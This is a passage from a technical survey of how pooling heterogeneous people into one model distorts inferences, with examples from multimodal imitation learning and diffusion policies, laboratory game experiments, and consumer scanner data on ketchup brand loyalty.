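The method then refits the policy to the weighted data and repeats both steps. A very large $\eta$ gives every action the same weight, so the fit is again maximum likelihood. A small $\eta$ concentrates the weight on actions that the policy already predicts well.

The steering example shows how this works. Suppose for simplicity that all drivers steer to exactly −1 or +1, and fit a Gaussian policy with mean $m$ and a fixed variance of 1. The right-hand drivers then get $e^{2m/\eta}$ times as much weight as the left-hand ones, so the next mean is

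$$m_{\text{new}} = \frac{e^{2m/\eta} - 1}{e^{2m/\eta} + 1} = \tanh(m/\eta)$$

If $\eta = 0.1$ and the mean starts at $m = 0.1$, it moves to 0.76 after one round and almost to 1 after two. If $\eta$ is 1 or more, repeated rounds pull the mean back to 0, and the policy heads for the obstacle. So the weighting avoids averaging only if the researcher makes $\eta$ small enough relative to the distance between the modes.

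Because a single policy would still ignore most of the data, Blessing and colleagues trained 50 policies together, each with its own weights, and added a term that favors covering all the demonstrations across the set. They measured how often the arm reached the finish and how evenly it used the 24 routes. The last column below shows their diversity measure, an entropy, as the number of equally common routes that would have the same entropy.

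| Method | Success rate | Diversity (0 to 1) | Equivalent number of routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture trained by gradient ascent | 20% | 0.00 | 1 |
| Mixture trained by expectation–maximization | 68% | 0.90 | 18 |
| Conditional variational autoencoder | 85% | 0.47 | 4 |
| Diffusion model | 72% | 0.64 | 8 |
| Information Maximizing Curriculum | 86% | 0.93 | 19 |

The autoencoder, which generates actions from a random hidden variable, succeeded almost as often as the new method, Information Maximizing Curriculum, but missed most of the demonstrated routes. The success rate alone would not have shown this. With only one or five policies, expectation–maximization averaged over routes and did badly, while Information Maximizing Curriculum still succeeded often by specializing in a few routes.

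The new method's advantage didn't extend to every task. In one task, people demonstrated pushing two blocks into two target zones, which they could do in four orders. The new method and the diffusion model both succeeded 52% of the time, and the diffusion model was slightly more diverse. Blessing and colleagues didn't ask in either task whether particular people preferred particular routes or orders, so the results measure how well the methods reproduce variety and would be the same if every person had been indifferent.

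### A reward with two peaks

If a quadratic reward is too simple, an obvious remedy is a more flexible one. Freymuth, Becker and Neumann (2021), in *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards*, build the reward from a series of classifiers. Each classifier learns to distinguish demonstrations from samples of the current model $q_t$. A well-trained classifier's output, before conversion to a probability, is

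$$\varphi_t(x) = \log \frac{p(x)}{q_t(x)}$$

where $x$ is a whole trajectory and $p$ is the distribution of demonstrations. Adding $\varphi_t$ to $\log q_t$ corrects the model where it was wrong. The final reward is the sum $\log q_0(x) + \sum_t \varphi_t(x)$, and when nothing remains to correct, it equals $\log p(x)$.

In one test, a simulated walker had to find an efficient path by going up or down at each of five steps. Freymuth and colleagues recovered a summed reward using a policy with 10 components, then trained a new policy with 25 components on that reward alone. The new policy found good paths that the old one had missed. A comparison method produced equally good policies during training, but new policies trained on its reward mostly returned to paths already found. The summed reward should therefore be more useful if something blocks the usual paths. All their tests used artificial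 demonstrations, and none involved people with different goals.

For the steering drivers, this reward has equal peaks at −1 and +1 and is 11.8 units lower in the middle. The policy it produces avoids the obstacle and reproduces the population's steering exactly. But the reward matches no individual driver's preferences, since each driver values one side 50 units more than the other.

The difference becomes important as soon as conditions change. Suppose the city charges 2 units for passing on the right. The two-peaked reward predicts that the share of drivers who do so will fall from 50% to

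$$\frac{e^{-2}}{1 + e^{-2}} \approx 12\%$$

It would stay at 50%, because 2 units is trivial compared with 50. Using two peaks instead of one fixes the averaging but doesn't correct the forecast.

### Diffusion policies

Since 2023, roboticists have often used policies that can represent several behaviors at once. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an action, or a short sequence of actions, remains. The network is trained to predict demonstrated actions from copies with noise added. Different starting noise can lead to different actions, so in principle the policy can pass the obstacle on either side. Flow matching similarly turns noise into actions by moving it along a learned velocity field. *MARS Policy* (2026) points out that this field is an average over modes, and that the variety comes from the random starting noise.

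Suppose again that drivers steer to exactly −1 or +1, and that training adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best estimate of the original action given a noisy value $y$ is $\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$. For $y = 0.5$, this is 0.06 when $\sigma = 3$ and almost exactly 1 when $\sigma = 0.3$. So a perfect diffusion policy averages the modes while the noise is large, then moves to one of them as the noise shrinks. A trained network has to learn this change from finite data.

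Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, found that a policy often uses one behavior far more than another even when the demonstrations are split evenly between them. In their main task, Push-T, a robot rotates a T-shaped block by 180 degrees, which it can do equally well in either direction. They paired each demonstration with its mirror image so that every training batch was exactly balanced. They trained ten policies from different random starts and ran each one 50 times. On average, a policy turned the block in its more frequent direction 97.6% of the time, and eight of the ten never used the other direction. The more frequent direction differed between policies, so the geometry of the task didn't cause the imbalance.

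The policies still covered about 95% of the target, so the usual performance score did not show that they had lost half of the demonstrated behavior. On a task with four equally common behaviors, one disappeared, but the policies still succeeded every time. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the ideal denoising function directly from the demonstrations, it produced both directions about equally often. The problem was therefore in what the network learned, not in diffusion itself. When they moved the noisy input from one mode toward the other, the network's prediction changed only 5.6% as much as it should have. With such a weak response, small random differences in training can push nearly every run to one side.

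Their remedy pairs each demonstrated action with nearby noise during training, so that different regions of noise lead to different modes. In Push-T, the favorite direction's share fell to 65% with no loss of coverage. A humanoid robot that had always used one hand began to use both equally, but its success rate fell from 75% to 60% on one task and from 100% to 90% on another. These figures come from a single training run per task.

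A policy trained to cover all the demonstrations can therefore produce only one mode, and chance can determine which one. When the data pools drivers who want different sides, this is worse than a deliberately mode-seeking fit, which would at least follow the majority.

### Do these policies succeed because they keep the modes?

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) argues that flow policies don't owe their performance on standard benchmarks to capturing several distinct behaviors. The paper compares flow policies with ordinary regression, which outputs a single action, on 28 benchmarks using the same networks. Flow was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that required high precision. In another test, the flow policy's randomly sampled action was replaced with the average of 64 samples. This average should have failed often if the samples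 had come from distinct modes, but the success rate fell only from 80% to 76% on the hardest of three tasks.

They explain that these datasets rarely contain two conflicting actions for nearly the same observation. A robot's observations have many dimensions and the demonstrations are few, so a network can learn to switch behavior in response to tiny differences between scenes. In a simulated kitchen where people had done chores in different orders, a deterministic regression policy produced about as many orders as the flow policy. In the block-pushing task, Blessing and colleagues guarded against this effect of scene differences by starting the robot repeatedly from the same position. *Towards Diverse Behaviors* (2024) likewise recommends measuring variety from fixed starting states, where a deterministic policy would score zero.

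Pan and colleagues have good evidence that most of these benchmarks don't need multiple modes, but one of their results is less clear-cut. They replaced human demonstrations with ones from a trained policy that always acted the same way in the same situation. The gap between flow and regression shrank from 20 percentage points to 8. They describe this as a slight narrowing, but it suggests that variation in the human data may have contributed a good deal to flow's advantage. (The new demonstrator may also have been easier to copy for other reasons.)

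Their explanation implies a problem for inferring rewards. If half the demonstrators prefer to pass on the left and each scene appears only once in the data, a network can link that choice to the angle of a shadow. A reward function fitted with an equally flexible network could then assign value to shadows and still fit the data well.

More varied demonstrations can also make the policies less reliable. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) reports that as the demonstrated paths became more varied, diffusion policies succeeded more often at first, then less often. It suggests that the policies were executing the wrong mode or interpolating between strategies. In driving, *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) found that a basic diffusion policy could represent conflicting left and right turns but was sometimes inconsistent in complex city traffic when it had no route showing which turn the passenger wanted.

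### Indifferent drivers and committed ones

Suppose a diffusion policy works perfectly and passes the obstacle on each side half the time. Two different populations could have produced its training data. In one, every driver is indifferent and picks a side at random on each trip. The two-peaked reward is then correct for everyone, and it doesn't matter which side the policy takes. In the other, half the drivers always want the left and half always want the right. The policy then takes the side its passenger doesn't want on half of all trips, even though every trip counts as a success.

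*MOSS* (2026) links different regions of the starting noise to recognizable behaviors, so that an engineer can choose which one the robot performs. But she still has to know which behavior the passenger wants, and a label such as "left" describes an action rather than a reward. Some drivers who go left may want the view, while others may want to avoid a pothole on the right and will lose that reason once the city repairs the road.

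Methods that clean the data can make these biases worse. Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, score each recorded state and action by how much it stands out from similar ones, label the half that stands out most as noisy, and use diffusion models to correct that half. This improved imitation when the noise was random and added by the researchers. With real people, the method could also "correct" a scattered minority whose actions were intentional.

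Collecting several actions for the same observation is more promising. Chew Chia (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, returned a demonstrator to exactly the same observation several times and recorded a new action each time. The more actions there were per observation, the better the policy matched the demonstrator's range of behavior. If an analyst did this with many drivers and recorded who made each trip, two trips per driver would be enough to tell a population of drivers who are each indifferent between routes from one in which each driver is committed to a single route.

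## Laboratory experiments on human choice

Laboratory experiments usually record who made each choice. Each person chooses many times, and the experimenter sets the payoffs. An analyst can therefore fit one model to everyone and a separate model to each person, then compare them on the same data. The subjects' true preferences are still hidden, because a subject may enjoy gambling or want to beat her opponent regardless of the payoffs.

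### Learning curves that no learner has

In 1956, the psychologist William Estes warned that a learning curve averaged over a group can have a shape that no member's curve has. Suppose that each day, one in five of the new drivers who haven't yet found a shortcut finds it and always uses it from then on. The share of drivers using the shortcut rises smoothly, from 20% on the first day to 36% on the second and 49% on the third. But each driver switches from never using it to always using it in a single day. A model of a single learner fitted to the average would gradually become more likely to use it.

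Averaging also changes the shape of curves that are smooth for everyone. Suppose that a share $e^{-rt}$ of a person's errors remains after $t$ practice sessions, so she removes the same fraction of her remaining errors in every session. If the learning rate $r$ varies across people according to a gamma distribution with shape $k$ and scale $\theta$, the average share of errors remaining is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\,\frac{r^{k-1}e^{-r/\theta}}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^k}\,dr = (1+\theta t)^{-k}$$

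This is a power curve with a rate of improvement of $k\theta/(1+\theta t)$. With $k = \theta = 1$, the rate falls from 1 at the start to 0.1 after nine sessions. No individual learner slows down, but the rate falls because slow learners account for a growing share of what remains, as with the monthly passes.

Psychologists have disagreed about whether learning follows a power curve. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* (Murre and Chessa, 2011) suggests that averaging across people could explain the disagreement. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort had reported exponential curves for individuals, while R. B. Anderson's simulations produced power-like averages from several kinds of individual curve, including exponential ones. A power curve in group data is therefore weak evidence about how any one person learns.

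Murre (2023) shows that averaging power curves tends to produce a curve of a different shape, but averaging logarithmic curves produces another logarithmic curve. If person $i$'s score is $a_i + b_i \log t$, the average score is $\bar a + \bar b \log t$, which has the same form. The average behaves like an individual because the coefficients that vary between people enter linearly, as in Gorman's condition for a representative consumer.

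### Long and short memories

People who play a game repeatedly can also differ in how much of the past they use. In *Individual Learning in Normal Form Games* (1997), Cheung and Friedman tested a model of belief learning. Some players were close to fictitious play, which gives all earlier rounds equal weight. Others were close to Cournot learning, which uses only the last round, and some were in between. Versions of the model that used one representative agent for all players fitted significantly less well and sometimes led to incorrect inferences.

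Suppose road A has been clear and road B jammed for 20 days, and then the two swap permanently. Drivers who consider only the most recent day switch to B after one day, and those who weigh all days equally switch after 21. An analyst who assumes that all drivers weigh the past in the same way might infer an intermediate memory, in which each day counts 90% as much as the day after it, and predict that everyone switches after six days. If half the drivers have short memories and half have long ones, nobody switches on that day. A city that planned extra buses for it would be too late for half the drivers and about two weeks too early for the rest.

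Learners may still fall into a small number of groups. *Unobserved heterogeneity and equilibrium* (2004) describes an experiment with a simple two-person game in which different theories of learning predict different behavior. The subjects clearly differed, but they followed only a few rules for turning information into choices, each with a simple interpretation. This supports fitting a few types of learner in that game, which was designed to make the rules easy to tell apart.

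### Differences in care

In quantal response equilibrium, players choose by the softmax rule and correctly anticipate how often others will choose each action. The usual version gives everyone the same rationality parameter $\beta$. In a 2000 study of games with two players and two actions each, Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber let $\beta$ vary between players and assumed that each player believes everybody else is just like her. This model fitted the data significantly better than one with a common $\beta$. But they found little support for the softmax prediction that larger payoffs would change behavior in the same way as a larger $\beta$.

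*Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) tested several kinds of difference between players on the same choices. The 74 subjects, students at Caltech and UCLA, each played up to 17 matrix games once, with a new random opponent each time. The table gives each model's negative log-likelihood, where lower is better.

| Model | Same parameters in every game | Separate parameters for each game |
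|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1329.0 | 1329.0 |
| One $\beta$ for everyone | 1192.0 | 1134.1 |
| $\beta$ varies between people | 1183.0 | 1132.3 |
| $\beta$ varies, and players underestimate others | 1164.4 | 1093.0 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1239.3 | 1103.2 |

In a cognitive hierarchy, players at the lowest level choose at random, and every other player chooses the best response to a mixture of the players at lower levels. The fourth model combines this idea with the softmax rule. In this model, careful players have accurate beliefs about less careful ones but assume that everyone else is less careful than they are.

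Within any single game, Rogers and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that everyone had the same $\beta$. They rejected it decisively when they required the same parameters in all 17 games, but letting $\beta$ differ between people improved the log-likelihood by less than 1%. They concluded that differences in $\beta$ were only a minor factor as long as players had correct beliefs about each other.

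This evidence that people are similar is weaker than it looks, because the models were fitted to the total number of times the group chose each strategy. Those totals leave out that as many as 17 of the choices came from the same person. Suppose half the subjects take the better of two options 90% of the time and half take it 60% of the time. The group then takes it 75% of the time in every game, as it would if every subject took it 75% of the time. But the number of good choices per person, out of 17, would have a variance of 9.3 instead of 3.2. An analyst could easily detect this difference from individual records, but not from the group's totals.

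The parameter estimates also suggest that the subjects may have differed a good deal. When Rogers and colleagues let $\beta$ vary evenly over an interval, the best fit across all the games was an interval from 0 to 0.24, the widest possible with an average of 0.12. This range runs from people who chose at random to people twice as careful as the average. The estimate with a single $\beta$ was 0.10, below that average, as we would expect from Golman's results on pooled estimates.

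Differences between games seem to have mattered more than differences between people. Letting the common $\beta$ change from game to game improved the log-likelihood by 58 points, compared with 9 for letting it vary between people, although the first change added 16 parameters and the second only one. An analyst who treats $\beta$ as a permanent trait may therefore predict a person's choices badly in a new game, even with a good estimate from an old one.

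### A bet that some people should refuse

The same subjects also played a betting game for 25 rounds. In one situation, the second player knew she would lose by betting, and in another she knew she would win. These two decisions are easy to judge because her best choice doesn't depend on her opponent's.

| | Bets when sure to lose | Bets when sure to win |
|---|---|---|
| Actual choices | 5.5% | 96.7% |
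| One $\beta$ for everyone | 12.9% | 78.7% |
| $\beta$ varies between people | 12.9% | 78.7% |
| $\beta$ varies, and players underestimate others | 4.8% | 95.2% |

Fitting one $\beta$ makes the second player look much more careless than she was, because it assumes the same amount of noise in these easy decisions as in the harder ones, which produced many losing bets. The estimated variation in $\beta$ was exactly zero, so letting it vary didn't help. But when Rogers and colleagues also let players underestimate each other, a model with varied players fitted best. An estimate of no variation can therefore mean that the analyst has allowed for the wrong kind of variation.

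Monetary payoffs alone don't show whether a choice was a mistake, either. In the early rounds of a previous version of this game, by Sonsino, Erev and Gilat, around 20% of the players who were sure to lose still bet. The stakes were only about 2.4 US cents per decision, so some of them may have accepted the loss for the fun of betting. Rogers and colleagues raised the incentives and gave people who refused the bet another uncertain game to play, so that refusing was less dull. Players accepted certain losses much less often, but because several parts of the design had changed, the comparison doesn't show how much of the earlier betting came from carelessness and how much from enjoyment.

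### Risk takers and planners

Choices between gambles have given some of the clearest evidence that people fall into distinct types. In 2010, Adrian Bruhin, Helga Fehr-Duda and Thomas Epper fitted a mixture model to data from three experiments, two in Switzerland and one in China. About 80% of the subjects distorted probabilities as prospect theory describes, for instance by treating a small chance as larger than it is. The other 20% came close to maximizing the expected amount of money. The model assigned nearly everyone to one of the two types with a probability close to one.

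Suppose that the first type, 80% of the population, values a ticket with a 10% chance of winning $100 at $20, and the second type values it at $10. A single-type model would represent everyone by an agent with the average value, $18, who overvalues small chances somewhat less than most people do. This agent would refuse a $19 ticket that 80% of people would buy, and would buy a $15 ticket that 20% would refuse. A regulator who relied on the model would also try to correct the judgment of the 20% who already calculate correctly.

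Most of the subjects who acted as social planners in Jackson and Yariv's experiment were biased toward the present. Only about a third of all the planners chose as if they cared solely about the sum of other people's utilities. The rest also seemed to care about how the benefits were divided. An analyst who fitted one set of preferences to all the planners would therefore pool both the different people each planner was choosing for and the planners' own ideas of fairness.

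### One reward for walkers and drivers

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), 52 people guided a simulated pedestrian across roads and 47 people overtook cars on a simulated highway. The method fits one reward to all the participants in a task, but mixes policies that look different distances ahead according to the current state. It predicted 65% of actions in the pedestrian task and 72% in the driving task, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method with unlimited foresight.

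The researchers tested the method on held-out maps and traffic scenarios, but with the same participants who had supplied the training data. The results are therefore good evidence that the method can predict how these people behave on new roads, and weaker evidence that it can predict how other people behave.

Kim and colleagues found that measures of inferred foresight correlated with participants' anxiety in one task and their impulsivity in the other. They interpret this as a difference in how far people look ahead. But a participant who steps in front of a car may have failed to anticipate it, or may care more about saving time than about avoiding a collision in a game. If one reward function is fitted to all participants, a difference in what they want can only appear as a difference in foresight or as noise. Fitting separate reward functions to the more and less anxious participants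 would be a useful check.

### Fitting each person separately

Most experiments are too short to fit a separate model to every subject well. Cabrales and García-Fontes (2000), in *Estimating learning models from experimental data*, simulated games of 30 to 50 rounds, a typical length for an experiment. Estimates of individual learning parameters were seriously biased, and so were estimates that ignored differences between people. Estimating how the parameters were distributed across people produced little or no bias. However, they chose the form of that distribution themselves and did not try every plausible one.

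More careful subjects can be harder to study. If a player finds the best strategy in the first few rounds and then repeats it, her later choices contain almost no information about how she learned. Cabrales and García-Fontes note that this can make it impossible in practice to estimate parameters that a long and varied record would reveal.

Short records also make identical people look different. Suppose every subject has $\beta = 1.1$ and makes 20 choices between two options that differ by one unit, so each has a 75% chance of taking the better option on each choice. About 96% of the subjects will take it between 11 and 18 times, and separate estimates of $\beta$ for these subjects will range from 0.2 to 2.2. Individual models always fit the choices used to estimate them at least as well as a pooled model does, so a fair comparison requires choices that were not used to fit either model.

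Even a long record may not describe one constant set of preferences. A subject who takes the safe option on 90% of choices in the morning and 10% in the afternoon has the same total as someone who was indifferent all day. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which parameters estimated from laboratory tasks were only partly stable from one session to the next. This could mean that people change, but noisy estimates would also differ between sessions.

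Whether an analyst finds any change can depend on the model. When Rogers and colleagues let $\beta$ rise over the rounds of the betting game, the log-likelihood improved by less than two points. When they instead let the average number of steps in the cognitive hierarchy rise, the log-likelihood improved by about twelve points.

Mixture models are often a good compromise between one model for everyone and one for each person, but they can sort people neatly into types that don't exist. Suppose each subject makes 50 choices between a gamble and a sure payment, and people's chances of gambling are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best-fitting pair of types gambles about 25% and 75% of the time. Given each person's number of gambles, the model would assign about 94% of people to one of the two types with a probability above 95%, even though the population has no gap. Adding more types would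 improve the fit but would not show that any of them was a natural group. Clear assignments like those in the 2010 study of risk takers therefore show that the subjects differed and that the model could reliably place them on one side of a line or the other, but not that they formed distinct types.

The cognitive hierarchy model did poorly on a stricter test, which is whether types found in one task carry over to another. When Rogers and colleagues estimated it separately for each matrix game, it fitted better than either equilibrium model with correct beliefs, but when they required the same parameter in every game, it fitted worst of all the models. The estimated average number of steps was zero in two games and almost 14 in another. If players belonged to lasting types who reasoned the same way in every game, these estimates should have been much closer.

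## Field data re-estimated with several types

Outside the laboratory, nobody assigns payoffs, so an analyst can't directly observe what shoppers or workers want. But she can fit a model to the same records twice, first assuming that everyone has the same preferences and then letting preferences vary between people, and see which estimates change.

If an estimate changes when the model allows for several types of people, it depends on the assumption that people are alike. The change doesn't show how large the original error was, because the second model can be wrong too. In *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Aguirregabiria and Carro (2021) simulated people whose habits they knew and whose tastes followed a complicated distribution. When they ignored the differences in taste, their estimate of the average effect of a past choice was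 off by more than 500% of its true value in the worst case. When they allowed for a few types, but not the right distribution, the estimate was still off by 58 to 93%.

The two fits also use different units. Leaving out lasting tastes shrinks every coefficient, so a coefficient can differ between the fits even if the behavior it describes is the same. Analysts avoid this problem by dividing each coefficient by the price coefficient, which expresses the effect in cents, or by reporting the effect as a percentage-point change in the probability of a choice.

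There is a formal version of the comparison, the Hausman test. It needs one estimate, $b_R$, that is right however tastes are distributed, and another, $b_M$, that is more precise but right only if the analyst has modeled tastes correctly. The statistic is

$$H = \frac{(b_R - b_M)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(b_R) - \mathrm{Var}(b_M)}$$

If the model of tastes is correct, $H$ exceeds 3.84 in 5% of large samples. In one of Aguirregabiria and Carro's simulations, a test comparing effects in percentage points rejected a wrong model of tastes in 80% of samples, while a test comparing raw coefficients rejected it in fewer than half.

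### Ketchup in Sioux Falls

Keane (1997), in *Modeling Heterogeneity and State Dependence in Consumer Choice Behavior*, made the comparison in unusual detail. He used supermarket scanner data from Sioux Falls, South Dakota, covering 5,353 ketchup purchases by 1,150 consumers over a little more than a year. The consumers chose among seven products: Hunt's, Del Monte and five sizes of Heinz.

Keane gave each consumer a loyalty score $G_t$ for each product, which rises when she buys it and fades when she doesn't:

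$$G_t = a\,G_{t-1} + (1-a)\,d_{t-1}$$

$d_{t-1}$ is 1 if she bought the product last time and 0 otherwise. Her reward includes $\lambda$ times the score, so one purchase makes the product worth $\lambda(1-a)$ more to her the next time. That bonus is multiplied by $a$ with every later purchase.

Keane first assumed that all consumers had the same tastes and estimated $\lambda = 1.985$ and $a = 0.813$, which gives a bonus of 0.371 for having bought the product last time. A one-dollar price increase lowered the reward by 1.453, so the bonus was worth as much as a price cut of about 26 cents (Keane gives 27). When he let consumers differ in their lasting tastes for each product, the bonus fell to 9 cents.

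His fullest model allowed for seven kinds of difference or persistence in taste. Consumers could differ in their tastes for particular products and in how much they liked a hidden quality that several products share. Temporary shifts in taste could affect similar products together and last from one purchase to the next. Household size could affect which product they preferred. Price sensitivity could vary with household size and income, and for reasons not in the data. In this model, the bonus was worth 5 cents to a typical family.

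Dividing Keane's other coefficients by the price coefficient in the same way shows that they moved much less.

| Equivalent price cut, in cents | Same tastes for all | Product tastes vary | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought it last time | 26 | 9 | 5 |
| Plastic bottle | 23 | 23 | 24 |
| Store display | 49 | 39 | 33 |
| Major advertisement | 55 | 46 | 43 |

Pooling everyone would have given a reliable estimate of what a plastic bottle is worth, but if the fullest model is right, the pooled estimate of how much a first purchase is worth to the manufacturer would have been off by a factor of five.

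The bonus rose from 9 cents to about 11 when Keane added tastes for the shared quality, although it had fallen at other steps. Some consumers switched often within a small group of products, and a model with only product tastes could fit that switching only by making everyone less loyal. With a taste for the group included, the model could fit the same switching with more loyalty. So adding one more kind of difference between consumers can move an estimate in either direction, and comparing one fit with types to one without may give a misleading idea of what a richer model would estimate.

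Keane also ran the test in reverse, leaving out loyalty and keeping only product tastes. Tastes then accounted for 48% of the variation that the recorded facts couldn't explain, compared with 31% when the model included loyalty. A researcher who assumes that people have no habits will therefore tend to overestimate how much their tastes differ.

### Long runs and price cuts

The single-type model also fitted badly, most clearly for long runs of the same product. On 681 occasions in the data, consumers bought the same product three times in a row and then made another purchase. The single-type model predicted 817 such occasions, and the fullest model predicted 669. Among consumers who had just bought the 28-ounce Heinz twice in a row, 54% bought it again, but the single-type model predicted 73%.

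Keane then simulated a 50-cent price cut on Hunt's, which normally cost about $1.10, at each consumer's second purchase. He used three of the models in the table below to predict sales on that occasion and afterwards.

| | Same tastes, with loyalty | Product tastes vary, no loyalty | Fullest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt's sales at the normal price | 145 | 140 | 143 |
| Hunt's sales at the reduced price | 372 | 409 | 448 |
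| Extra sales over the next eight purchases | 69 | 0 | 56 |
| Share of promotion's gain taken from 32-ounce Heinz | 31% | 38% | 54% |

(Keane calls the last model's response a 313% increase, but 448 is 313% of 143, so the increase is 213%.)

The two models' forecasts of later sales are closer than their estimates in cents would suggest. Total sales over the next eight purchases rise by 17% in the single-type model and 12% in the fullest one. Keane describes the second effect as roughly 40% of the first, but it is about 70% by his own totals. One reason the forecasts are close is that loyalty fades more slowly in the fullest model, taking about seven purchases to lose half its strength instead of three to four. By the tenth later purchase, the two models imply the same bonus. Another reason is that more consumers respond to the price cut in the fullest model, so more are left with a bonus.

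Hunt's would probably make the same decision about the promotion with either forecast. Heinz might plan a different response, because the models differ on how concentrated its losses would be. The 32-ounce bottle loses the most sales in both. In the single-type model it loses only slightly more than the 28-ounce bottle (70 against 65), but in the fullest model it loses more than twice as many as the 28-ounce bottle (165 against 71), because it resembles Hunt's in size. The single-type model spreads the losses more widely because it has no consumers who particularly want a 32-ounce bottle. The closed-route example had the same error, where the pooled reward predicted the wrong road for the fuel savers.

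### Does the habit survive?

After all seven controls, Keane's estimate of $\lambda$ was 1.346 with a standard error of 0.379, so he concluded that some of the loyalty was real. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, reached the same conclusion about packaged goods. The inertia they found remained when they allowed for a flexible distribution of tastes, and it did not come from moods that last across several purchases. They then asked what causes it, for example whether buying a product changes people's preferences or whether people avoid the trouble of searching for alternatives.

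The main reason for doubt is the initial-conditions problem, since a consumer has usually been buying ketchup for years before her first scanned purchase. Keane gave everyone a starting score of zero. To check whether this mattered, he refitted the model to the 329 people with at least six purchases, and $\lambda$ was 1.348, almost the same as before.

That check is weaker than it looks because those 329 people made 61% of all the purchases in the full sample, so the two estimates were bound to be similar. They also averaged only ten purchases each, and both fits used the same starting score. In *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019) used simulations and several shopping panels to study simple treatments of the starting point. They found that the wrong treatment can bias the estimated effect of past purchases by a factor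 of 2 to 2.5, even in relatively long records. Aguirregabiria (2022) reports in *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity* that biases of this size appear in panels that span more than three or four years. Keane's estimate of 5 cents could therefore still be far from the true value, though his results leave little doubt that 26 cents was far too high.

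Aguirregabiria also notes that economists who estimate models of this kind often allow for only two or three types. Keane's estimates changed a lot as he added different kinds of variety, so an estimate made with two types might still change if more were added.

### Averages without a model of tastes

Aguirregabiria and Carro avoided modeling the distribution of tastes. They started from the method described earlier, which finds the habit coefficient $b$ by comparing histories such as 0011 and 0101 so that each person's taste cancels out. But $b$ alone doesn't determine how much a past purchase changes behavior, because the same $b$ has hardly any effect on a household that nearly always buys Heinz anyway. Economists had generally believed that finding the average effect required knowing the distribution of tastes, which short records can't reveal.

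For two options, a few lines of algebra show why they don't need it. Suppose a household buys Heinz with probability $p$ if it bought Heinz last time and $q$ if it didn't. Both depend on its tastes, but in a logit model the odds always differ by the factor $e^b$:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^b\,\frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p(1-q) = e^b\, q(1-p)$$

The effect of the past purchase on this household is then

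$$p - q = p(1-q) - q(1-p) = (e^b - 1)\,q(1-p)$$

The product $q(1-p)$ is the probability that the household switches between Heinz and another brand twice in a row, whichever it starts with. The average effect over all households is therefore $e^b - 1$ times the share of three-purchase histories that contain two switches, which the analyst can find by counting. If $b$ were 0.25 and 20% of histories contained two switches, a past purchase would raise the probability of buying Heinz by about 5.7 percentage points on average.

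Aguirregabiria and Carro applied the multi-brand version to 9,562 ketchup purchases by 996 regular buyers, also in Sioux Falls. They estimated how much a brand's share would rise if every household had bought it last time. If all households had the same tastes, the rise would equal the gap between the brand's repeat rate and its market share. The last column gives their estimates from histories of eight purchases.

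| Brand | Repeat rate | Market share | Effect if tastes are identical | Effect with unrestricted tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz | 79.0% | 66.7% | 12.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Hunt's | 32.3% | 15.6% | 16.7 points | 2.3 points |
| Del Monte | 34.1% | 12.2% | 21.9 points | 1.3 points |
| Store brands | 27.2% | 5.5% | 21.7 points | 2.5 points |

Past purchases account for between 3% and 14% of the apparent persistence, and lasting tastes account for the rest. The estimated effects of past purchases have standard errors of around one percentage point, so only those for Hunt's and the store brands are clearly above zero. When Aguirregabiria and Carro used histories of six purchases instead, none of the four effects was clearly above zero.

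The figure for Heinz is the least reliable. Their model sets the habit for Heinz, which has two thirds of the sales, to zero, and they call this a normalization. That would be correct if there were only two brands, because a habit of buying either one would have the same effect on the order of purchases. With four brands, it is an assumption that the data could contradict. If Heinz were habit-forming, a household that had just bought it would be more likely to choose Heinz over Del Monte than if it had just bought Hunt's. The model also leaves out prices, which Keane included.

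Keane also found that past purchases mattered little compared with prices, so that result is closer to Aguirregabiria and Carro's than they suggest. The main disagreement is over whether the small remaining effect of past purchases exists for every brand.

### What the data show without a logit model

The estimates in the table are precise partly because the logit model assumes that everyone has the same habit coefficient and that tastes only shift the odds up or down. Alexander Torgovitsky's dynamic potential outcomes model, published in 2019, drops these assumptions. It gives each person two possible choices at every date, only one of which the analyst sees: the choice she would make if she had bought the brand last time and the choice she would make if she hadn't.

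The Heinz figures show how much is lost. Households had bought Heinz last time on about 66.7% of occasions, and they bought it again on 79.0% of those, or 52.6% of all occasions. On the other 33.3%, nobody knows whether they would have bought Heinz if they had bought it last time. If every household had bought Heinz last time, its share would have been between 52.6%, if they chose it on none of those other occasions, and 86.0%, if they chose it on all of them. Compared with its actual share, that is an effect of between −14 and +19 points. If the analyst assumes that buying Heinz never makes anyone less likely to buy it next time, the range is 0 to 19.

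This calculation uses only pairs of purchases. Longer histories can narrow the range if the analyst assumes that people respond in a similar way over time. But Aguirregabiria reports that Kong, Dubé and Daljord, who applied Torgovitsky's model to brand choice in 2022, could not reduce the effect to a single number without a randomized experiment. The data are consistent with both the tiny effect in the table and a much larger one. The reason to prefer the tiny one is the logit model's assumption about how tastes and habits combine.

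### Which estimates move

In the economists' records, allowing several types changed the estimated effect of past choices the most. That effect fell by a factor of about five in Keane's ketchup data, and the change in Heckman's employment records was even larger. The weights on product features changed less, and the estimated value of a plastic bottle hardly changed.

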